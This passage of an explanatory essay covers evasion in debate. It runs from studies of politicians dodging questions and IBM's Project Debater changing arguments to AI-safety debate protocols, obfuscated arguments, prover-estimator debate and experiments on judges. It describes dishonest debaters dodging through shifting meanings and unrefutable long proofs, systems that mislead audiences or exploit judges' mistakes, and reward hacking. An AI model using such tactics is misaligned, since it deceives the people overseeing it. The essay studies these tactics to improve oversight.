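In every study, people were worse at remembering the question when the speaker had answered a different one. Many thought the question had matched the answer. In the first study, 40 per cent of those who had heard the question about drugs said it was about health care. The size of the effect is less certain, since the share of people who remembered the question after watching the same mismatched video ranged from 39 per cent in Studies 1 and 4 to 67 per cent in Study 3.

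Rogers and Norton think that people miss these dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like and trust the speaker. When they told viewers to watch whether the speakers answered their questions, 69 per cent identified the question about drugs. Interest in politics, crudely measured by whether viewers had voted in the 2008 presidential election, did not seem to help.

A more obvious mismatch also helped listeners remember the question. In the second study, 70 per cent of listeners remembered it when the speaker responded to a question about the War on Terror with the answer about health care.

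These listeners also rated the speaker lower, at an average of 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 6 that combined trust, liking, honesty and capability. He scored 3.46 when he answered the right question and 3.28 when he answered the question about drugs by talking about health care, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the third study, a fluent answer to the wrong question scored higher (3.24) than the correct answer filled with pauses and "um"s (2.78). An automated debater that always speaks fluently avoids that lower rating whether or not it answers its opponent's point.

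The researchers call remembering the question "dodge detection", but a listener can remember the question without thinking the speaker dodged it. When the speaker answered a question about the War on Terror by talking about health care, listeners who remembered the question rated him much lower (correlation −0.49). When the question was about drugs, remembering it made almost no difference (0.08). Many of those listeners evidently knew what the question was and still did not hold the answer against him. They may have thought health care was a reasonable response to a question about drugs, in which case they had not missed anything.

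Harvard Magazine's *The Art of the Dodge* (2012) overstates the finding by reporting that almost nobody in the drugs condition could remember the question. It also quotes Rogers as saying, "I don't think that dodging is lying", although he considers dodging a problem for democracy.

Keeping the question on the screen was the most effective remedy. A debate organiser could similarly display the opponent's main points while the automated debater replies. The wording would have to be specific. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" could make a dodge easier, and "shops" alone would fit almost any remark about retail. In a debate, unlike in their experiments, an opponent with another speech to come can also tell the audience which points are still unanswered.

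### Telling a true reply from another speech

In *Out of the Echo Chamber*, Orbach, Bilu and colleagues at IBM (2020) examined a related problem, whether people could tell a reply from a speech that merely opposed the same motion. They collected more than 3,600 speeches by professional debaters. Most debaters who opposed a motion had listened to a particular speech in favour of it and recorded a reply.

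Some debaters replied explicitly, in a section that directly addressed the other speaker's arguments. Others replied implicitly, dealing with the same issues without such a section. The researchers showed readers one speech in favour of a motion and three to five speeches against it, and asked which of the opposing speeches was a reply to the first. The table compares three expert annotators, three crowd workers and the software method that did best overall.

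| | All replies | Explicit replies | Implicit replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 85.6% | 91.7% | 76.4% |
| Crowd workers | 48.9% | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Best software overall | 51.1% | 80.4% | 41.2% |

Guessing would have been right about 25 to 37 per cent of the time, depending on the set of questions. Crowd workers were therefore not much better than chance at recognising implicit replies, even though they earned a bonus for correct answers and had transcripts, whereas a live audience has to rely on memory.

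The software compared the words in the two speeches, which works well when a debater refers directly to what the opponent said. Human experts also looked for a response to the first speech's main issue, quotations and specific examples from that speech, and issues raised in the same order.

A reader can choose wrongly in this test without misjudging the arguments, because debaters who support the same motion often make similar points, and a response to one may also answer another. Still, the results suggest that listeners rely heavily on signposting. Without it, they may give a debater too little credit for a real reply, or fail to notice that there was none.

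### Whether Project Debater's shifts are dishonest

The Verge's reporter felt that Project Debater was trying to "dissemble" when it did not address Noa Ovadia's test for subsidies. IBM's Jeff Welser defended the change of argument as something people do too.

The comparison with people is accurate but a weak defence, because people often mislead each other too. The Verge's reporter had already made the comparison, and thought the tactic would make you trust a human debater a little less. A person who has not understood can also ask for clarification, but nothing in the published design lets Project Debater do so.

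The opposing view is that changing the argument leads the audience to believe the system has answered a point when it has not. The space debate supports this view because Project Debater was giving the speech meant for responding to its opponent, and it stayed close to her subject. An answer about the economic return from space exploration sounds like a response to an argument about what governments should subsidise, much as an answer about health care sounds like a response to a question about drugs.

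However, Project Debater normally introduces a direct reply by restating the opponent's claim. If it adds new material without a restatement, it is making a silent shift rather than presenting the material as an answer, and attentive listeners could learn to tell the difference. In the telemedicine debate, the system suggested that its opponent was afraid of innovation. That remark is harder to defend if the system meant it as a reply, because he had apparently not expressed any such fear.

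Nobody seems to have asked the 2018 audience whether they thought Project Debater had answered Ovadia's test. The second view, that a change of argument can mislead listeners, is therefore unproven, though it is plausible, especially for listeners with little experience of debating. The first view, that such a change is normal human behaviour, does not really contradict it, because normal behaviour can still mislead people.

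### What intent adds

A threshold rule compares a score with a fixed number and does not represent what the audience believes, so the system cannot intend to deceive anyone in the way a politician can. That may affect who deserves blame, but the listeners end up with the same false belief.

The designers' intentions still matter, because they choose the threshold and decide what the system does below it. The earlier formula for when to rebut shows how an audience's mistakes could influence that choice. With its invented values (a gain of 3, a loss of 5 and 1 for other material), the threshold was 75 per cent. At 80 per cent, a rebuttal is worth 1.4 on average, more than the 1 for other material, so the system answers the point.

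Suppose listeners often mistake the other material for an answer, and this raises the material's value from 1 to 2. The threshold then rises to 87.5 per cent, so the system will avoid a point even when it estimates an 80 per cent chance that it has understood it. The program contains no instruction to deceive, but in this case it changes the subject only because listeners mistake the other material for an answer.

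One way to test a threshold is to ask whether its designers would keep it if the system announced every shift of argument. If they would, the threshold serves only to prevent misunderstandings. IBM's stated aim of high precision and Welser's denial that the system plays tricks both fit this description. But if designers adjusted the threshold to win as many votes as possible, they could exploit the audience's mistakes without meaning to.

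The system can easily announce a change of argument when it has a low-scoring match for the opponent's point. It could say, "My opponent may have been making a point about fairness, but I am not sure I understood it." When it has no match, it can't name a specific point, but it could still tell the audience at the start that it answers only the points it recognises and may miss others. This would take a few seconds of speaking time and might lose the system some votes.

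### Whether winners answer their opponents

If listeners often miss a dodge, debaters might lose little by ignoring each other. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) looked for a connection between responding to opponents and winning in 108 public debates. Intelligence Squared held these debates in the United States between 2006 and 2015, and later hosted Natarajan's debate against Project Debater. Two teams of experts gave opening statements, discussed the motion for about half an hour, and then made closing remarks. The team that gained more of the audience's votes won.

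The researchers measured how the teams used each other's ideas by tracking words. For each team, they found the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from the other team's, and called these its talking points. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the talking points of the side in favour included "debt" and "boomer", while its opponents' included "economy" and "volunteer". The researchers then calculated how much of each team's contribution to the discussion consisted of its own talking points and how much of the other side's.

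They also identified "discussion points", words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. A typical debate had about ten. In the debate on millennials, a speaker defended the young as "digital natives", and an opponent replied that people from the previous generation had founded the companies that made them so.

Winning teams took up more of the points their opponents raised during the discussion than losing teams did (p < 0.01, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if there were no real difference). They also seemed to cut back more on their own talking points after the opening statements, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.08). Winners also moved further away from the two sides' combined talking points (p = 0.05), spending more of their time on other material instead of simply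 working through everything their opponents had said at the start.

A debater can use an opponent's word without answering the opponent's point. To check for this, three annotators read 50 discussion points in context. They found that the other side challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven, while four cases were unclear. They rejected the remaining 13 as not real discussion points, often because the speakers were using the same word for different ideas. Zhang and colleagues report that the other side challenged 78 per cent of valid points, which roughly matches 26 of the 33 clear cases but is well above the 52 per cent those 26 make up of all 50.

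The researchers then used the measures to predict the winners of the 105 debates that did not end in a tie. Their model was right 63 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent when it used only the most informative measures. The better model made roughly 15 more correct predictions than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Predictions based on laughter and applause were right 60 per cent of the time, and those based on the number of words and turns did no better than chance.

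These results do not show that answering an opponent causes a team to win. Skilled debaters may respond more often and be more persuasive for other reasons, such as better evidence or more charm. Weak opponents could produce the same pattern, because a team facing them will find more points to challenge and will probably win anyway. Questions from the moderator and the audience also affect what each side talks about.

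A better test would randomly assign listeners to one of two recorded versions of a speech by the same speaker, one that answers the opponent's main point and one that changes the subject. Rogers and Norton did something close to this with a single answer, and found no clear penalty for a similar but irrelevant one. Chalaguine and Hunter's strategic chatbot also changed more opinions than their baseline, though no more users felt that it had addressed all their points. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the debate transcripts that audiences reward answers.

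### Whether language models notice evasion

A program might help by showing the audience which points a debater has avoided. Most research on detecting evasion is about interviews, where the question is usually easier to identify than an opponent's argument is in a debate.

Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues organised a competition to classify politicians' answers, described in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). The dataset contained 3,756 questions and answers from White House interviews between 2006 and 2023, according to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes one of the entries. Systems had to label each answer as a clear reply, a clear non-reply or ambivalent (open to more than one interpretation). They could also try to name the type of evasion, such as dodging or deflection.

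*CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that the best of 41 submissions reached an average F1 of 0.89 across the three broad labels, while the median was 0.72. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) found that its system had the most difficulty telling ambivalent answers from clear replies, which human annotators also disagreed about. Systems are even less reliable at naming the type of evasion. In *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026), giving the model worked examples did not consistently improve its choice of type, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

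Company executives' answers to financial analysts show a similar pattern. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested models on 1,000 answers that people had labelled direct, intermediate or fully evasive. An intermediate answer gives related information but sidesteps the question. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Direct | Intermediate | Fully evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 |
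| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 91.2 |

The models were best at detecting full evasion, but that category includes open refusals such as "we don't provide that granularity", which mislead nobody. Answers in the intermediate category, which seem to address the question, are more likely to fool listeners, and models detect them less well. People struggle with them too, since 10 of the 11 disagreements between two human annotators involved this category.

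Models can also misclassify cautious answers as evasive. Ma and colleagues trained a smaller model for the task, and in about half of its errors it labelled a direct answer "intermediate". In one case, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, and the executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The model treated the vague "soon" as a sign of evasion. A detector that makes this error could penalise a debater for admitting uncertainty, even when the debater answers the point.

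Similar problems affect language models that act as judges. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant. One conversation in each pair contained a single deliberate flaw, such as evasion, self-contradiction or an invented answer. The judge had to pick the better conversation, find the faulty turn and name the flaw.

Weaker judges labelled far too many flaws as evasion. The researchers chose among seven types of flaw with equal probability, so evasion should account for about one in seven. The most extreme judge labelled more than half of all flaws as evasion, 41.6 percentage points above the true share. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest judge, stayed within two percentage points of the true share for every type. A weak judge's accusation of evasion is therefore poor evidence that a debater has avoided anything.

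Other judges err in the opposite direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on answers to Korean legal questions with those of human evaluators. The verdicts agreed 88.3 per cent of the time, but the model often accepted generic answers that the humans marked down for lacking necessary details, such as the name of the responsible ministry. This resembles a judge accepting "the economy cannot be the only consideration" as a full answer to an argument about particular shops. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a single case in which the benchmark's reference scores were wrong, giving 2 to a short, correct "no" and 4 to a long, irrelevant answer. A judge that also preferred the irrelevant answer would appear accurate when measured against those scores.

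These studies all concern answers to questions, but a debater has more proper ways to respond to an argument than an executive has to answer a question about revenue. A debater who concedes the loss of trade and argues that children's health matters more has replied fully, but a detector trained on interviews might classify the reply as a change of subject.

### Whether adversarial debate teaches the public anything

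Arthur Applbaum, the political philosopher who watched a recording of Natarajan's debate for The New Yorker, had a more general objection. He took the case for a debating machine to be that hearing skilled debaters would give people a deeper understanding of political questions and make them better-informed citizens, and he thought it "straightforwardly" would not. In his view, the adversarial format emphasized technical questions and obscured ethical ones, and Natarajan had won with stock objections that contained almost nothing specific to preschools.

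Noam Slonim, who led the project, hoped to use the technology differently. He had been applying Project Debater's algorithms to people's online arguments against COVID-19 vaccination, and imagined that everyone might one day have an "argument check" on their phone, like a grammar check, to help them make arguments that were true as well as convincing. This could be useful, but it supports much of Applbaum's point, since it would help people without staging a debate.

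A more direct reply is that an opponent has a reason to look for problems the other side would rather not mention. When Natarajan brought up health care, he raised the partly ethical question of whose needs should come first. A citizen who had heard only Project Debater's opening speech might not have thought to ask it. The audience poll on who had taught people more adds little, because people's impressions of what they learned are weak evidence of deeper understanding.

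This benefit depends on each side testing what the other says. Among other rebuttals to Project Debater's main argument, Natarajan said that preschool could cause "huge psychological damage" by showing children that their classmates were cleverer. The New Yorker's writer thought Natarajan had won when he first watched the debate, and had to rewatch it to see how little Natarajan had rebutted. The audience in the hall voted after hearing the debate once.

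## Unanswerable arguments in debates used to supervise AI

A wrong verdict does little harm at a public debate, but it matters more if developers use it to train an AI system. Developers might want to train on debate verdicts for work that people cannot check themselves, such as a program too long for anyone to read. A judge who could not tell whether the program is safe might still tell which of two AI debaters is right about one small part of it.

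In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using debates to supervise AI. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, training debaters to win should also train them to be honest.

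### Why debaters must not change the argument

A weak judge could settle a hard question if the debaters narrow their dispute to something the judge can check. Suppose a debater claims there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. When its opponent asks it to split the count, the debater claims five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. At least one of these counts must be wrong. The opponent challenges the first, the debater splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge then only has to check whether, say, 9 is prime. A dispute about the first million numbers would take about 20 splits.

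Irving and colleagues use a similar example and prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE. This class includes many problems the judge could never work through alone.

The method works only if the dishonest debater sticks to the disputed count. If it could respond to an objection about the numbers up to 10 with a new claim about the numbers up to 30, the debate might never reach anything the judge can check. Irving and colleagues therefore treat a change of argument as a defeat. In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that an express service takes only two weeks. But if Alice responds to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she should lose, because she has admitted that Alaska was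 not the best answer. Prakken's relevance rule, by contrast, lets a player leave an argument unanswered and raise a new one that changes who is winning.

The proposal also differs from competitive debate in how it treats unanswered points. If a debater gives ten reasons and one of them is a lie, its opponent should be able to win by exposing the lie, even if the other nine go unanswered. This rule is harder to apply when a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence, because one of them can be wrong without making the conclusion wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

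The debaters also choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Neither debater has to defend an answer it believes is false, whereas Project Debater might.

Debate can fail even if nobody changes the argument, because the honest debater may have no refutation to give. Irving and colleagues say the judge should reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that its ignorance is justified. But debates would not settle any questions if a debater could always win by arguing that the question is too hard.

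In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This setting favours debate because a revealed pixel has a fixed value, so the debater cannot later say that it meant something else.

### How human debaters escaped refutation

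Debaters who argue in words can more easily evade an opponent's argument. In *Writeup*, a 2020 report on research at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which people played the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, while the other defended a wrong answer by any means available. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

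The first debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In a debate about a melting iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The other asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked a different question to gain control of the discussion. Judges found it hard to remember which objections the debaters had answered.

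The researchers responded with stricter rules. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the ones they had adopted by December 2020, including these:

| What the dishonest debater does | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Steers away from a weak point | The next round deals only with one claim and one objection to it |
| Makes true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
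| Changes what a claim means | The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater |
| Keeps returning to the same question | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic |
| Overstates a probability | The score depends on the accuracy of the probabilities |

The last rule is necessary because counting wins would reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. A debater that says 99.99 per cent will beat one that says 98 per cent whenever the claim is true, which is 98 per cent of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 higher than its opponent when the claim is true but about 5.3 lower when it is false, so it does worse on average.

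The rules in the first report also require a debater to either concede or challenge objections. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument. If the debater challenges an objection, it may become the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

If a debater has a 60 per cent chance of winning by conceding an objection but only a 30 per cent chance by disputing it, it should concede. A language model that overestimates its chances in a dispute might dispute the objection anyway.

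However, Barnes and colleagues were unsure what a judge should infer from a concession. A debater that is about to lose has little to lose by raising a doubtful objection. If its opponent has a 95 per cent chance of winning after conceding the objection and a 90 per cent chance of defeating the objection, the opponent does better to concede, even though the objection is probably wrong. A judge who treated every concession as an admission of error would then be misled.

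### Holding a debater to its meaning

Limiting each round to one claim revealed another way for debaters to avoid rebuttal. Suppose a debater argues that X is true, that X implies Y, and that Y is therefore true. If X has two meanings, the debater can use one to defend the first step and the other to defend the second, even though neither meaning supports both steps.

In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The ice alone displaces more water after the air escapes, but the total amount displaced does not increase, and water spills over only if the total increases. The dishonest debater could say it meant only the ice when the honest debater challenged the claim about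 displacement, then include the air when the honest debater challenged the conclusion that water would spill over.

Each debater had only 250 characters for its argument, which made it hard to explain the trick to a judge. The judge also could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters are sometimes ambiguous too.

Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The honest debater questions a copy of its opponent from the moment it made the claim. The copy has no information about which step the honest debater will attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If the copy answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can attack the conclusion about spilling. If the copy's answer includes the air, the honest debater can attack the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the contradiction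 to the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote. The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge one of the answers. Debaters can also insert references to earlier statements, and the judge can trust these references to reproduce the exact words. A debater can still choose a misleading quotation.

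Researchers can restart a language model from an earlier point in the transcript, but they cannot copy a person. Barnes and colleagues had human debaters return to an earlier round when an answer surprised their opponent. They also proposed teams of two, in which the second member would see only the earlier part of the debate.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be larger. It also helped in practice, in several of the researchers' examples. They thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat cross-examination by saying nothing specific enough to attack. But such a debater would have trouble making its own case, because an argument needs specific claims.

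### A false proof with one faulty step

Cross-examination can force a debater to commit to an argument, but it does not help an opponent who cannot find the mistake in it. Elizabeth Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But when she argued for the wrong answer using the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, she could not find the flaw in her argument.

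Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the faulty one, even though both know the conclusion is false. Their simplest example concerns a very large number. A fast test can prove that the number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater could still claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater would have to find a factor to know which.

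Suppose a debater argues that a bridge is safe, using a 100-step calculation in which one step is wrong. Its honest opponent has learned from thousands of earlier designs that a bridge like this will fail, but cannot turn this experience into reasons that the judge could check. When the opponent examines the calculation, each step looks 99 per cent likely to be correct.

The honest debater cannot truthfully say "step 37 is wrong", because it thinks that step is almost certainly right. If it guesses a step, it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the flaw. Repeatedly halving the proof does not help either, because the debater has to guess which half contains the flaw each time and needs about seven correct guesses in a row to reach the faulty step.

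The honest debater can only say "one of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which," and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound proof. If the judge rejects every proof that receives this objection, no long proof will be accepted. But if the judge accepts every proof in which nobody finds a flaw, the judge will approve the unsafe bridge.

The judge learns very little from checking a few steps. Suppose the judge initially thinks the proof is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one faulty step. The table shows the probability that the proof is flawed after the judge checks a number of random steps and finds them all correct.

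| Steps checked | Probability that the proof is flawed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 9% |
| 95 | 5% |

The judge has to check 95 of the 100 steps to bring the probability down to 5 per cent, so debate saves almost no work.

The judge could also go wrong by treating the honest debater's doubts as independent. If each step had a separate 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all 100 would be correct about 37 per cent of the time. But the honest debater knows that one step is wrong, so the chance that all 100 are correct is zero. It has to explain that its doubts are connected, so that if the first 99 steps are right, the last one is certainly wrong.

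Random checks work much better if a false conclusion requires many errors. If 20 of the 100 steps were wrong, checking ten at random would find at least one error about 90 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They believe many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

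Researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. One method is to choose a relevant claim that is about 50 per cent likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong, argue that it is true and supports the answer, and then repeat. Each new claim sounds like something an honest debater might say. Arguments about the factors of a large number might be a misleadingly easy case, because a judge could learn that finding factors is hard and distrust that kind of argument. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

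### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make debaters write out every step in a form the judge can check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates of this kind in which an honest debater can succeed with a manageable amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may be able to verify an answer with a short computation whose human-readable version would be far too long to write out.

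*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the practice of following one path through a long argument but changes what the second debater has to do. The first debater, the prover, gives an answer and divides its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is right instead of having to say which one is wrong. The prover then has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

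For example, in the false proof about the bridge, the method allows only a few claims per round, so the prover starts by dividing the 100 steps into five groups of 20. The estimator rates the conclusion as certainly false but has no information about where the flaw is.

| What the estimator judges | Probability that it is correct |
|---|---|
| The whole proof | 0% |
| Each of five groups of 20 steps | 80% |
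| Each of five groups of four steps, within the group the prover chose | 96% |
| Each of the four remaining steps | 99% |

At each stage, the prover chooses one claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. Suppose it chooses a group of 20 steps and says that 80 per cent is too low. The protocol then checks this figure against the estimator's more detailed probabilities for the smaller groups. A random draw from those probabilities produces a possible set of verdicts, which either supports the group or does not. The prover gains 0.2 points if it does and loses 0.8 if it does not, before the protocol scales the points for that round. Since the verdicts support the group 80 per cent of the time, the average gain is:

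**0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0**

The prover would also average zero if it said that 80 per cent was too high. It can average more than zero only by finding a probability that it can tell is too high or too low. In the last round, a human judgement of a single step replaces the random draw.

The estimator must also specify how the groups' probabilities depend on each other. It has estimated that exactly one of the five large groups contains the flaw, so one group fails in every random draw and the whole proof fails too, which matches its estimate of 0 per cent for the whole proof. If it had instead given each group an independent 80 per cent chance of passing, all five would pass in about a third of the draws, and the prover could gain points by claiming that 0 per cent was too low.

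At the start, the protocol also rewards the prover if its answer agrees with a verdict drawn from the estimator's probability for the whole question. The estimator gave a 0 per cent probability that the bridge is safe, so the dishonest prover gets no reward here either, even though nobody can refute its argument.

### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results, one of which protects against false arguments. For any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average payoff close to what its correct answers earn, even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each round contains only a few claims.

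That limit matters because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. The factor is 64 for two claims, about 33,000 for five, and a 91-digit number for 100.

The other result protects honest provers under two assumptions. The prover must be able to correctly answer every smaller question that arises, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

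The paper gives the example of a debate about whether most studies of a drug find that it works. Suppose two thirds of them do. Removing that majority would take serious errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. At worst, a doubt of 25 per cent about each favourable study therefore becomes complete doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

A chain of reasoning is more fragile because every step is necessary. If a proof has five steps and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 5. With 100 such steps, that chance could reach 100 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that their method takes much less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims per round, and in such a chain ρ is not much smaller.

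An honest prover with a correct 100-step proof may therefore lose, because the estimator can doubt each step slightly and the prover cannot show that the doubts are unreasonable. The protocol cannot distinguish this proof from the false one, so it rejects both. The prover has to look for a sturdier argument. If the claim is about a computer program, the prover might supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them matter little. If no sturdier argument exists, the protocol rejects a correct answer to avoid accepting false ones.

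The rewards may also be hard to learn from. An honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least:

**1 / ρ^(d + 1)**

Here d is the number of times the prover divides the argument before a person checks a claim. With d = 3 and ρ = 4, this is 1/256, or about 0.004, although the last round alone can change the score by almost a full point. The average difference between an honest and a dishonest prover could therefore be small compared with the variation from one debate to the next.

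The original version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this with a different definition. The results are mathematical, with recommendations for future experiments. The paper proves that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will turn a language model into one. Models that overstate their chances of winning a debate may also give poor probabilities for the claims made in it.

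### Whether debate helps judges

Experiments have mostly tested simpler debates, and they measure whether judges reach the right answer more often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) contrasts two early studies that used questions about short stories. A 2022 study found that debate did not help, and a 2023 study found that it did. The paper reports that the 2023 researchers credited longer debates, judges who could not read the story, and the chance for judges to ask questions.

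Two studies from 2024 showed more clearly that hidden information matters. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who could not see the source text, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

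Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debaters that had no private text but were more capable than their judges (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. For example, one debater might say that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, and the other that it only funded early research. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words.

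The researchers assigned each debater a statement and required it to argue consistently, partly to stop the two debaters from converging on the same view. The debater with the false statement therefore could not abandon it, unlike the debaters in Irving and colleagues' proposal, who may both defend the right answer.

The human part of the study had 507 participants across five conditions, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. In one condition, participants questioned a single AI "consultant" that argued for an assigned answer. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after. The votes come from a further analysis of the debate judgements that used groups of people instead of individuals.

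| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in ordinary debate and in both votes were statistically significant. But participants in ordinary debate began well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some might have improved just by guessing again. Their final score corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, which on its own is not clearly better than chance. The results are encouraging, but the 16-percentage-point gain probably exaggerates the effect.

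Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy. Accuracy in those groups rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after they read the debate, and was 62.2 per cent after the discussion. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75.0 per cent, but left only 27.6 per cent of the judgements. A supervisor could use the confident judgements for training and set the others aside.

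The same debates affected language models less consistently. This table gives the results for judges that the researchers had not told to adopt a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

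Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve through debate than people did. After the debate, every model except Gemma was still much more accurate than the human judges.

The researchers also instructed the judge models to start from a true or a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy then rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, so the paper's title is a little too sweeping. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to become more committed to whichever belief it was given. When that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent after the debate. This may partly reflect the instructions, which told the judges to argue from an assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

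Some results raise doubts about whether lies are harder to defend. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time and a wrong one 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The judges discussed a debate they had read, and their beliefs came from a prompt, so these results are only indirect evidence about trained debaters.

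Carro and colleagues also describe newer experiments that use debate for training. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved a model's mathematical reasoning by training it in debates before a weaker judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

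None of these accuracy figures measures how well debate handles an obfuscated argument. Carro and colleagues' questions were mostly about facts and needed little step-by-step reasoning, and a debater with 300 words has little room for a proof of 100 steps. A more direct test would give the dishonest side a long argument with one known error that its opponent cannot find. Researchers could require the honest side to name a faulty step in one version of the debate, let it give probabilities in another, and compare how often the judge accepts the false conclusion. They would also need to include sound arguments of the same length, because a judge could avoid accepting any false proof by rejecting every long one.
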